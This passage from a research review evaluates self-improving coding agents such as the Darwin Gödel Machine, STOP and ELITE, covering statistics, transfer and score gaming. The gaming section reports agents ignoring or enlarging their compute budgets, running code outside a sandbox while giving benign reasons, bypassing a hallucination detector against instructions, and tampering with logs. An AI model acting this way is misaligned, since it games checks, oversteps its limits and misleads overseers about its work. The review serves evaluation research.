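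2. **Repeat runs.** New runs of the whole search, with a fresh-task score for each, show whether the method usually produces such a gain. The controls need repeating too. Three runs each of the Darwin Gödel Machine and its fixed-modifier control on SWE-bench would cost about $96,000, so a cheaper benchmark such as Polyglot is the practical place to start.
3. **Equal budgets.** A rival search gets the same total spending, and the first agent gets as much computation per task as the final one. The first comparison tests the search method and the second tests the scaffold it found.
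4. **A strong starting scaffold.** The search begins from the best available human design for the same model. A gain that passes the earlier checks from a weak start shows that the search can build a competent agent. Only a gain from a strong start shows that it can improve on one.

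## Checking that a higher score reflects better work

An agent's score can rise on fresh tasks, in repeat runs and with equal budgets even though its work is no better, if it has found a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking, or gaming the score. Unlike a lucky score, which tends to fall on a rerun, a gain from a flaw in the measurement recurs every time. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because a search keeps whatever scores best, including a variant that exploits a flaw by accident.

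### An impossible accuracy and ignored budgets

Zelikman and colleagues found an obvious case of a misleading score while building STOP's parity task, in which a solution predicts the labels of 20 strings. Their first formula divided the number of correct predictions by the number of strings, but it didn't check that the predictions had the expected shape. When a rewritten program returned them in a different shape, the formula raised no error and gave an accuracy of over 1000%.

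That result was obviously not real, but a smaller error that raised the score from the seed improver's 61% to 85% would have been much harder to notice because it would have looked like the progress the researchers were hoping for.

The second problem concerned the limits on how many model calls and evaluations an improver could make. At first the seed improver's prompt stated these limits, and Zelikman and colleagues did not always enforce them strictly. Most early rewrites kept to the limits, but the ones that ignored them performed better, so the search selected those. Later rewrites often dropped the limits from the prompt, supposedly to simplify it, and at least one program tried to give itself a larger budget.

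Here the scores were accurate, but the gain came from extra computation rather than a better search method. Zelikman and colleagues moved the limits into the description of the utility, which the improver receives but does not rewrite. The improver can still ignore these limits, so a program outside it has to count the calls and block any that exceed them.

The same paper also measured how often a model breaks a restriction when no search is rewarding it. GPT-4 wrote 10,000 independent rewrites of a seed improver that was supposed to run solutions in a sandbox, a restricted environment. A simple text check found that 0.42% of the rewrites appeared to run code outside the sandbox. Adding a warning to the seed did not reduce the rate (0.46%, not a significant difference). When the code included a comment on the change, it gave a harmless reason such as efficiency.

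Even a rate this low matters in a search. Among 200 independent rewrites, the chance of at least one such violation is about 57%, and if that violation raises the score, the search can select the rewrite that contains it.

### A perfect score for the wrong variant

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to search for a scaffold that would stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from making up tool results. When its input is very long, the model sometimes writes out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one example, it wrote that six Django tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, although it had not run any.

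Each variant attempted three SWE-bench tasks, and a detector searched the logs for invented tool calls. On each task, a variant could earn up to one point for avoiding them and, if it avoided them completely, up to one more for using real tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

After 150 iterations, the second-best variant scored 1.67. Its ancestors had first improved the records of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as removing invented calls from the model's output. Zhang and colleagues judge that the variant partly solved the problem without gaming the score.

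The highest-scoring variant reached 2.0 after only two modifications to the original agent. It had bypassed the detector, despite an explicit instruction not to, and had not solved the problem.

Ranking by score would put this variant first. Testing on more tasks would not have exposed the problem, because a broken detector would find no invented calls in any of them. The problem is visible only in the code change, which Zhang and colleagues publish.

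The researchers hid the checking code from the agent while it modified itself. The agent gamed the check more often when it could see the code, though they give no rates. Hiding the code seems to help, but it did not prevent gaming by the variant that scored 2.0.

### The official tests in the diagnosis prompt

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main SWE-bench run, o1 receives the official tests for a failed task before it suggests a change to the scaffold. The new variant's score depends on tasks from the same set, so information about the tests could pass through o1's suggestion into the scaffold, and a higher score might not reflect better work. In the extreme case, the scaffold would contain the solution to a particular task. In a milder case, o1 would suggest a change that sounds general but happens to suit what those tests check.

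Zhang and colleagues raise the extreme case themselves. In response, they inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorised solutions or of overfitting to particular tests. They also note that the improvements often carried over to other tasks and models.

The inspection is good evidence that the best variant does not contain stored solutions. All six patches that produced the variant are published, and a stored fix for a Django bug would be easy to spot among changes to an editing tool.

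Reading a general rule gives weaker evidence against the milder kind of leak, because it doesn't show how much of the rule's benefit depends on these tasks. For example, retrying after a patch that changes only test files makes sense for fixing bugs, but it also suits a benchmark on which such a patch can never succeed, and it would be wrong for a user who had asked for more tests. o1 could have suggested this rule without seeing any official tests, so the rule is not evidence of a leak either.

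A stored solution to one task is useless on a different task, so memorisation can't explain gains on another benchmark. It could explain gains that persist when only the model changes, because the tasks stay the same and a stored solution would work just as well with the new model. The results on other tasks therefore show that some of the 30-point gain is general, but not that all of it is.

A more direct test would repeat the run without the official tests in o1's prompt, or have o1 diagnose failures on one set of tasks and score the variants on another. A check that takes less compute could use the existing logs to see whether, among the tasks the first agent failed, the final variant solves a larger share of those whose tests o1 saw than of the rest. The comparison would have to account for difficulty, since o1 was more likely to see tasks that many variants failed.

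### How often agents game their scores

AIDE² provides the most informative measurement for an agent that rewrites its own scaffold. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one step of a neural network's computation on a graphics processor. No tasks of this kind had influenced the search. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran on its own. The researchers then put each kernel into a program that trains a neural network and measured the speed-up again.

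The evaluation covered 38 combinations of kernel and training program, with speed-ups averaged over three runs. A combination counted as gaming if the kernel was more than 2% faster when run on its own but, in the training program, either crashed or lost over half of that speed-up.

| Agent | Rate | Combinations implied by the rate |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 55% | 21 of 38 |
| Agent accepted at step 47 | 39% | 15 of 38 |
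| Final agent, accepted at step 85 | 32% | 12 of 38 |
| Human-built agent | 39% | 15 of 38 |

The fall from 21 to 12 is about two standard errors, so it is probably real. The final agent's lead over the human-built one is only three combinations, which could easily be chance. The definition also counts honest failures, such as a kernel that turns out to be slow in a setting the agent never saw. An agent that finds fewer speed-ups of any kind will get a lower rate, so readers need to consider the rate alongside the number of real speed-ups.

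One likely reason for the fall is that AIDE² selects agents by their scores on hidden data. In three runs, about a quarter of the rewrites it rejected after grading had beaten the current best agent on the visible score. Some of those differences must be noise, but a search that relied on the visible score would have selected different agents.

The final agent also repaired one task's scoring script, which had crashed the whole evaluation when a single test case failed. The repair was useful, but earlier and later agents' grades on that task are not strictly comparable, and part of the final agent's higher grade may come from the repair.

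The Red Queen Gödel Machine, by Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, replaces its evaluators during a run. When it switches to a new evaluator, it deletes every score the old one gave. In a control run that kept the old scores, the new evaluator hardly changed the ranking.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports higher rates for agents that repeatedly rewrite a solution while their own scaffold stays fixed. The visible score improved but the hidden one did not in 73.8% of attempts to speed up GPU kernels and 46.8% of attempts at programming-contest problems. These figures are not directly comparable with the AIDE² figures, which use a different definition.

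On the kernel tasks, the share with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. Longer optimisation against a visible score therefore needs more checking.

Asking the model to check itself did not reliably reduce gaming. When it reviewed its work after every visible improvement, the gaming rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on contest problems.

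In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) examined published runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and three other systems. They looked for code changes that make results or records untrustworthy, such as saving a perfect accuracy in place of the real one. To test possible AI auditors, they planted pairs of edits, one faulty and one harmless, in recorded code changes. The auditor they chose, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 74.9% of the faulty edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

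In the real runs, Luna flagged at least one problem in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations and 73.6% of Hyperagents'. The final best agents had an average of 3.5 flagged problems for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 for Hyperagents, some from the first ten iterations.

The audit counts inaccurate log entries whether or not they affect the score, so its rates don't measure score gaming. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main runs, the score comes from the benchmark's tests, not from the agent's logs.

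False alarms may also account for many of the findings. If Luna wrongly flagged 6.3% of all harmless edits, an iteration with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. The real chance is probably lower, because the planted harmless edits closely resembled faulty ones and most ordinary edits don't. The audit shows where a person should look, but it can't measure how much of either system's gain is genuine.

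### What to ask for

Someone judging a reported gain should first ask where the checks run. Neither the agent nor any other model that proposes changes, such as o1 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, should be able to read or change the scoring code, the official tests or the records that the score depends on.

The scoring program should reject impossible values, such as an accuracy above 100%. It should also flag implausible results, such as six tests that finish in a thousandth of a second or a perfect score after two small modifications. A flag is only a reason to read the code, since a real improvement can also look implausible.

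A person should read at least the changes that led to the final variant. This is feasible for six patches but gets harder in longer runs, and Srikanth and colleagues describe their discovered agents as complex and difficult to interpret. An AI auditor can help by screening every change first. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Luna searched 1,801 samples for faulty edits for about $8. But it missed a quarter of the planted faults, so a person should still read the changes that led to the final variant even if the auditor finds nothing wrong.

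Finally, a report of improvement should include a second measure that the search never uses. Iacob and colleagues add a learned reviewer to the coding tests, which can pick up qualities the tests miss, such as whether code is easy to maintain. But their search uses the reviewer's verdicts, so agents can adapt to the reviewer too. Similarly, AIDE² hides some scores from the agent being tested but still uses them to pick the winner, so part of the winner's score may be due to luck. The kernel test avoids both problems because its results had no influence on the search. If the main score rises while a measure like this stays flat or falls, the gain is in doubt, even if nobody has found a flaw in the main score.

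## Testing the result with other models

A scaffold that raises the score with one model may barely raise it with another, and developers replace their models every few months. There are two ways to test a self-improving agent with a different model, and they measure different things.

There are two ways to test a result with another model. One is to run the finished scaffold, unchanged, with the new model. This tests whether the scaffold transfers, which matters to anyone who hopes to search with a cheap model and then use the scaffold with an expensive one. The other is to repeat the whole run from the first scaffold with the new model, which tests whether the search procedure works with that model.

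Passing one test does not imply passing the other. A weak model may be unable to write a good scaffold but still benefit from one that a stronger model wrote. A search procedure may work with every model yet produce scaffolds that each suit only one of them.

### Repeating the run with a weaker model

Zelikman and colleagues repeated the whole STOP procedure with GPT-3.5 and with Mixtral, an open-weight model. The average score on new parity problems fell with both models. Only three of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 improved by at least 3%.

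With the seed improver, GPT-3.5 scored 65% and GPT-4 scored 61%, so GPT-3.5 did not fail because of a worse starting position. Zelikman and colleagues think GPT-4 scored lower mainly because it more often wrote elaborate solutions that ran out of time, such as one that trains a neural network for a thousand rounds.

When GPT-3.5 rewrote the improver, its ideas were mostly sensible, including genetic algorithms and local search, but its code was often too simple or wrong. Some runs also stopped making progress. When most rewrites make the improver worse, the best-scoring one may be an improver that mistakenly returns any solution it receives unchanged. In the next round, this improver receives its own code and returns that unchanged too.

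Mixtral was poor at improving parity solutions, but its scores fell more gradually. Its changes to the improver were small and mostly harmless, such as rewording the prompt, adding documentation or caching results.

These runs show that STOP needs a capable model, but not which task requires that capability, because the same model rewrites the improver and, when the improver calls it, writes the parity solutions. Giving GPT-3.5 an improver written by GPT-4 would help separate the two roles.

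*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the model rewriting the scaffold from that of the model attempting the tasks, though not for coding. Nine models each rewrote a scaffold for web search, office work and general agent tasks, while one fixed model attempted the tasks. The original scaffold scored 29.7 on 448 held-out tasks, and rewriting raised the score by between 6.2 points with Gemma-4-31B and 16.6 points with GPT-5.6 Sol. Since the model attempting the tasks never changed, the differences in gains must come from the model doing the rewriting or from chance differences between runs. The gains would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks, because Huang and colleagues picked tasks on which better scaffolds tend to score higher.

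So even the least successful of these newer models improved a scaffold for another model. A weak model can still limit improvement on harder tasks. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) found no meaningful gain in an environment based on the game NetHack, where the model was too weak and the feedback too poor.

### When a capable model gains little

A run can also fail to improve the score because the model makes few errors that a scaffold can fix. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated one search procedure with three models in each of eight programming languages. Each run had three rounds on 20 tasks, followed by a test on 50 held-out tasks, with three attempts at each.

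With Claude Haiku 4.5, the final scaffold beat both the first scaffold and a human-designed one in all seven non-Python languages. The gain with GPT-5-mini was small in every language.

Yang and colleagues explain this by the kinds of errors the successful scaffolds corrected. Typical errors were submitting code that doesn't compile, submitting without running the relevant test, and editing a test file in a way that prevents the hidden tests from being installed. A scaffold can prevent all of these with a rule or a check. GPT-5-mini seldom made such errors. It failed mostly because it looked for the bug in the wrong place or repaired it incorrectly, which a general rule does little to prevent.

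GPT-3.5 gained little because it could not reliably write a better scaffold, and GPT-5-mini gained little because it made few errors that a better scaffold could correct. When a repeated run shows little improvement, researchers need this kind of error analysis to tell whether the model or the search was the cause.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* comes closest to repeating the Darwin Gödel Machine's run with other models, since it used the older system as a comparison. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 13.3 points on SWE-bench when GPT-5 modified the scaffold and GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks, and 6.8 points on Polyglot with two Qwen3-Coder models in these roles.

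Both gains are less than half as large as in the original runs, but this is weak evidence that the procedure works less well with these models. Each search stopped after 800 tests, whereas testing the 41 working variants in the original SWE-bench run on 60 tasks each would alone have taken about 2,500. The gains are also only eight tasks and about four, and each comes from the best of several variants, so luck may account for much of them.

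### Moving the Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer by running the first and final scaffolds with models they had not scored during the search. The standard errors below treat the two scores in each row as separate samples.

| Tasks | Model | First scaffold | Final scaffold | Gain in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (200) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 | 4.5 |
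| SWE-bench (200) | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| SWE-bench (200) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 | 4.4 |
| Polyglot (225) | o3-mini, scored in the search | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| Polyglot (225) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Polyglot (225) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 | 4.5 |

On SWE-bench, the gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about nine standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. The gain with o3-mini is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size could be from about 1 to 19 points.

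A new model makes its own attempts, so a lucky score in the search does not carry over to it. These results avoid most of the bias from picking the highest scorer. But the same 200 tasks guided the search, so a scaffold adapted to them could have an advantage on them with any model.

On Polyglot, each Claude model solved about three more tasks with the final scaffold than with the first. A net gain of three tasks cannot be statistically significant. Even if the final scaffold solved three tasks that the first did not and lost none, two equally good scaffolds would produce that result by chance one time in eight.

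The Polyglot results don't support the claim that the improvements generalise across models, although Zhang and colleagues read them that way. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 10. They do suggest that the scaffold helped the Claude models less than it helped o3-mini, since the gains differ by more than two standard errors.

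Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also been used in the Polyglot run, where it wrote all the changes to the scaffold. The resulting scaffold clearly helped o3-mini, but the test does not show that it helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This makes sense because the search selected changes by o3-mini's scores.

### Why the gains differ so much

On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved fewer tasks with the first scaffold than o3-mini or its own predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the final scaffold, it solved the most by a wide margin. It seems more likely that something in the first scaffold held Claude 3.7 Sonnet back than that it is a worse programmer than the other two until it gets better tools.

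The whole-file editing tool is an obvious possible cause, because it can make a model fail even when the model understands the bug. If so, much of the 40.5-point gain came from fixing a flaw that a better-designed first scaffold would not have had. Adding only the `str_replace` tool to the first scaffold and running it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet would test this.

The tool would matter much less on Polyglot, where the agent mostly writes a short solution in a single file. There, both Claude models scored higher with the first scaffold than o3-mini did with the final one. The search may have corrected errors that o3-mini made and the Claude models didn't, which would fit Yang and colleagues' explanation for GPT-5-mini. This is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues do not report the kinds of errors each model made.

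The smaller SWE-bench gain with o3-mini has at least two possible causes. The model may be too weak to use the extra tools and attempts, or the scaffold may suit Claude models in particular. The one large transfer gain was between two models from the same developer, so it is weak evidence of how well the scaffold would work with an unrelated model.

### A new model and a new benchmark together

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* also tests a finished scaffold with another model. In a larger run than the comparison above, the system (HGM) used up to 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The score rose from 53.2% to 61.4% with GPT-5 mini attempting the tasks. The researchers then ran the final scaffold on SWE-bench Lite, first with GPT-5 mini and then with GPT-5.

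Lite has 300 tasks, but 93 of them are also in Verified. This leaves 207 that the search had not used.

| Scaffold and model | 207 unseen tasks | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First scaffold, GPT-5 mini | 34.8% | 44.0% |
| Final scaffold, GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 49.0% |
| SWE-agent (human-designed), GPT-5 mini | 39.6% | 47.6% |
| Final scaffold, GPT-5 | 48.8% | 57.3% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.3% | 56.7% |

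With GPT-5, the final scaffold solved 71 of the 93 shared tasks (76%) but fewer than half of the unseen ones. Familiarity could explain the gap, but so could the human screening for Verified, which the shared tasks had passed.

The table has no score for GPT-5 with the first scaffold. Replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 in the final scaffold raised the score on unseen tasks by 8.7 points, but this measures the benefit of a better model. GPT-5 might have scored 40% with the first scaffold, which would mean the final scaffold helped, or 50%, which would mean it made the score slightly worse. The paper needs this comparison to support its conclusion that the design transfers robustly across models.

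The final scaffold with GPT-5 solved one more unseen task than SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. This shows that the combination is competitive, but the two systems differ in both model and scaffold.

Another test used GPT-5.1 Codex mini and SWE-Bench-Live Lite, a more recent benchmark. The final scaffold solved 27.0% of the tasks, ahead of the previous best of 24.7% on the benchmark's leaderboard. Again, both the model and the tasks changed, and there is no score for the first scaffold.

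### A low starting score again

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, include the missing baseline. Their system, MGM, builds on HGM but gives the agent more evidence for each change, either its logs from two tasks or the logs of two variants that attempted the same task. They ran HGM and MGM with a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and then ran the finished scaffolds with two DeepSeek models. All the scores come from the 60 SWE-bench tasks used in the search.

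| Model | First scaffold | HGM's scaffold | MGM's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, used in the search | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

With only 60 tasks, the standard errors of these gains are eight or nine points. Both gains with V4-Pro are about three standard errors or more, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. MGM's gain with V4-Flash is just under two standard errors, and HGM's is about one. MGM's scaffold beat HGM's with every model, but only by three or four tasks each time.

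Both scaffolds helped the new models more than they helped the model used in the search, and V4-Pro's score rose from the lowest to well above V4-Flash's. As with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first scaffold seems to have been a poor fit for the stronger model.

In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 98 of 120 SWE-bench tasks with the paper's first scaffold, which was adapted from the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The 120 tasks include the 60 from the Darwin Gödel Machine's early test stages, which Liu and colleagues also use. Even if the model solved all 60 of the other tasks, it must have solved at least 38 of the shared ones, compared with 30 in the MGM experiment, and the true difference is probably larger.

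The two experiments may have used different versions or settings of the model. Still, the comparison suggests that a starting score of 50% reflects the set-up as much as the model. The first scaffold in *SelfSearch* also edits files by overwriting them, so that tool alone does not necessarily severely limit a strong model. Yang, Kong and Jo had changed the loop that runs the model and its tools, and other first scaffolds may lose points because of this loop.

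Liu and colleagues also report that a scaffold evolved on Polyglot with the Qwen model solved 96.9% of the full benchmark with V4-Pro. They give no score in the main text for V4-Pro with the initial scaffold, so it is unclear how much the search contributed.

### Exchanging scaffolds in both directions

Of these tests, the one in *SelfSearch* has the most balanced design. During the search, the agent modifies itself using records of its earlier attempts, without seeing any benchmark tasks or scores. One search used GPT-5.6 Sol and the other used DeepSeek V4 Pro, and each produced two final scaffolds. Cheaper models from both families then ran all four scaffolds on the 120 tasks.

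| Scaffold | Score with DeepSeek V4 Flash | Score with GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| First scaffold | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| Scaffold A from GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.3% | 77.5% |
| Scaffold B from GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| Scaffold A from DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.7% | 79.2% |
| Scaffold B from DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.7% | 76.7% |

All four scaffolds tested with the other model family scored two to five tasks above the first scaffold. GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly better with the DeepSeek scaffolds than with those from its own family, the opposite of what we would expect if the gains were family-specific. This suggests that a scaffold's quality may matter more than which family wrote it.

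However, none of the four gains is clearly larger than chance. Yang, Kong and Jo report how many tasks two agents both solved, so a standard error can be calculated from paired results for scaffolds that stayed within their family. With V4 Flash, one of these scaffolds solved nine tasks that the first scaffold had failed, but failed three that the first had solved. This is a gain of five points, with a standard error of 2.8 points. If about as many outcomes changed in the exchange, the largest gain there, 4.2 points, is about 1.5 standard errors.

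The agreement between the four gains is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two gains for each model are measured against the same baseline. If the first scaffold scored low by chance, both gains would look larger than they are. The high starting scores also left little room for a large gain.

Two other works report that scaffolds remain useful with other models. Huang and colleagues found gains with models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM families, and *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) swapped ELITE's scaffolds between two models.

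### What a convincing test needs

When a scaffold is tested with a new model, the baseline should be run with that model too, on the same tasks and with the same limits and number of attempts. At a minimum, the first scaffold should serve as a baseline, because otherwise a gain from a better model can be mistaken for a gain from a better scaffold. A good human-designed scaffold should also be included, because if the first scaffold happens to handicap the new model, comparing against it alone will exaggerate the gain. With GPT-5 mini, HGM's final scaffold solved 11 more of the unseen tasks than its first scaffold but only one more than SWE-agent, so the choice of baseline can make a large difference to the measured gain.

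Measured gains range from 1 to 40 points, so testing one new model is not enough. The test should include models from more than one developer, some weaker and some stronger than the one used in the search. Testing a weaker model shows whether the scaffold depends on abilities that only the original model had, and testing a stronger one shows whether the scaffold still helps when the model makes fewer avoidable errors. Scores with the initial scaffold don't reliably indicate which models are stronger, as the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V4-Pro show.

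The number of tasks a test needs depends on the size of the gain and on how many tasks change outcome. If a tenth of them change, as in the *SelfSearch* example, the test needs about 300 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain. If three tenths change, which is plausible for a heavily rewritten scaffold, it needs more than 900 tasks for the same chance of detecting that gain, and about 230 for a ten-point gain. Sixty tasks are enough only for very large gains. Publishing the result for each task along with the percentages would let readers do the paired calculation themselves.

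## Testing the result on other tasks

Most of the tests with other models kept the tasks the same, so they can't show whether an agent codes better in general. Testing that requires tasks that played no part in the search. These may be close to the selection tasks, such as similar exercises in another programming language, or further away, such as bug reports for an agent that evolved on exercises. *Hyperagents* went further still, moving agents from paper review and robotics to maths grading.

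### Five new problems for one improver

Zelikman and colleagues took one improver that STOP had produced in four rounds on noisy parity and ran it, unchanged, on five other problems.

| Problem | Starting solution | After the seed improver | After the chosen improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Maximum cut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
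| String Grid Distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |

In 3-SAT, a program looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. In maximum cut, it divides a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. In quadratic assignment, it places facilities at locations as cheaply as possible, and this version also includes preferences for where each facility goes. String Grid Distance is a puzzle from a programming competition.

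The chosen improver beat the seed on all five problems, by 1.5 to 53.9 points. The table has no standard errors, so the smallest gain may be due to chance.

Extra sampling could explain much of the rest, because the seed stops after one batch of prompts. If each batch on 3-SAT produced a perfect solver 21.2% of the time and nothing useful otherwise, keeping the best of six batches would score 1 − 0.788⁶, or 76%, which is about the chosen improver's score. The greedy improver would be a better comparison than the seed, but Zelikman and colleagues report its score only for noisy parity.

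The researchers picked this improver because it had done well on noisy parity. Its scores on the other problems are new measurements, so that choice can't inflate them through luck. But because the improver came from a good run of STOP, the table doesn't show what a typical run produces. The five gains also aren't independent confirmations, since a single useful feature of the improver, such as taking more samples, would raise all five scores together. Testing the final improver from every run would show how often STOP produces one that transfers to other tasks.

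### From one language or benchmark to another

Zhang and colleagues tested a small change of task by running the Darwin Gödel Machine on only Polyglot's Python exercises, then evaluating the resulting agent on all six languages. It did slightly better on Python than the agent from the main run, and worse on the other five languages. It still clearly beat the first agent and Aider in those five, so most of the improvements were not specific to Python.

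The tests in different languages overlap, however, because Polyglot includes some exercises in more than one language. For example, the 50 tasks of the main run include the exercise "wordy" in Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. The prompt that asks o1 to diagnose failures on Polyglot also names all six languages. If the Python-only run used the same prompt, o1 could have suggested changes for languages the run wasn't scored on.

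Moving between SWE-bench and Polyglot is a bigger change. The variant that did best on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. The variant that did best on Polyglot solved 24.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements reflect general skill rather than overfitting to one benchmark.

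The Polyglot result supports them. On 225 tasks, the gain of 14.7 points has a standard error of 3.8 points. The variant evolved on SWE-bench also solved only four fewer tasks than the variant evolved on Polyglot.

The SWE-bench result is much weaker evidence. A score of 24.5% corresponds to 49 of 200 tasks, nine more than the first agent solved. The gain of 4.5 points has a standard error of 4.2 points. Comparing the two agents task by task might give a smaller standard error, but the gain would reach two standard errors only if the agents' outcomes differed on no more than about 20 tasks.

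Both tests apparently changed the model too. The 14.2% baseline is the first agent's Polyglot score with o3-mini, and the 20.0% baseline is its SWE-bench score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Comparing these results with the earlier ones for the same two models gives the following gains, in percentage points.

| Where the scaffold evolved | Model in the test | Gain on SWE-bench | Gain on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
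| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.0 | not reported |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 10.0 | 14.7 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | not reported | 16.5 |

The scaffold found by the search on SWE-bench helped o3-mini at least as much on Polyglot, which that search had not used, as on SWE-bench. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the scaffold found by the search on Polyglot made no clear difference on either benchmark. The gain seems to have depended more on the model than on whether the search had used the tasks. The most useful missing result is the SWE-bench scaffold's Polyglot score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because that test would change the tasks but keep the model used in the search.

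### How ELITE changes an agent without scoring it

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* reports a later experiment with much less favourable transfer results. The experiment compares the Darwin Gödel Machine and HGM with ELITE, which never scores a variant on a task during the search.

In each round of ELITE, the model reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at one limitation. The agent implements every proposal separately, starting from the same parent. Ordinary scripts then discard any variant that doesn't compile, can't load its tools or changes files it shouldn't. The agent reads summaries of the remaining patches, studies a few in full, and writes one new patch that combines the mechanisms it judges compatible. If the merged variant passes further checks, such as whether each tool call gets a matching result, it replaces the parent.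 Otherwise the parent stays for the next round.

In one round, for example, one patch made the command-line tool report whether a command had failed, and another let it read very long output without timing out. The merged tool did both. In a small test, it returned 100,000 lines of output with the correct error code.

This procedure does not guarantee that a merged variant is better than its parent. In one run, the system accepted five merged variants over ten rounds, and later testing showed that two of them had lowered the score. ELITE could not detect these drops, but the final variant still scored well above the first agent.

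### Gains that stayed on the selection tasks

All three systems started from the same agent and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash both to modify the scaffold and to attempt the tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine and HGM used scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their searches. Afterwards, the researchers ran each final agent on those 60 tasks again, and on 50 tasks from each of SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. The table gives averages over three runs of each system, with the change from the starting agent in brackets.

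| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% (+26.7) | 63.3% (−0.7) | 62.7% (−1.3) |
| HGM | 88.3% (+28.3) | 65.3% (+1.3) | 64.7% (+0.7) |
| ELITE | 85.6% (+25.6) | 73.3% (+9.3) | 69.3% (+5.3) |

The three systems gained about equally on Pro. On the other two benchmarks, the Darwin Gödel Machine and HGM barely changed the scores, while ELITE improved both.

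ELITE's lead is unlikely to be due to luck in individual runs. Each of its three runs beat all six runs of the other systems on both Verified and Polyglot. If the systems were equally good, this would happen on any one benchmark about one time in 84.

The choice of tasks is a bigger concern, because every agent attempted the same 50 tasks on each benchmark. ELITE's lead over HGM is four tasks on Verified and a little over two on Polyglot, and another set of 50 could change that gap. The Verified tasks come only from Django and Sphinx. The Pro tasks may not be typical either, because scores close to 90% are surprising on a benchmark with so many broken tasks.

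The Darwin Gödel Machine also had a much shorter run than in the original experiment, which lasted 80 rounds. The researchers stopped it after about 800 task attempts to match HGM's budget. Going by the reported rates, it made about 25 modifications per run, compared with 59 for HGM and 80 for ELITE.

An equal dollar budget for every system would have favoured ELITE instead. Its runs took 4.9 hours and cost about $8, compared with 16 hours and about $30 for HGM, and 43 hours and about $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

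The researchers tested their own method and chose the tasks and settings for all three systems. Five of the eight had also worked on HGM, so they at least knew how to run that system properly. Nobody outside the group has repeated the comparison yet.

### Did selecting by score cause the poor transfer?

An obvious explanation is that selecting variants on 60 Pro tasks favours changes that suit those tasks. The same paper's results for altered versions of ELITE allow a partial check of this. Full ELITE and the version without validity checks each ran three times, and the others once.

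| Version | Uses task scores | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELITE | No | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Picks one of seven variants by score | Yes | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Picks one of seven by the model's judgement | No | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| Picks one of seven by comparing them in pairs | No | 85.0% | 72.0% | 46.0% |
| Makes one change per round | No | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
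| Puts seven proposals directly into one patch | No | 78.3% | 72.0% | 66.0% |
| Skips the structured proposals | No | 85.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
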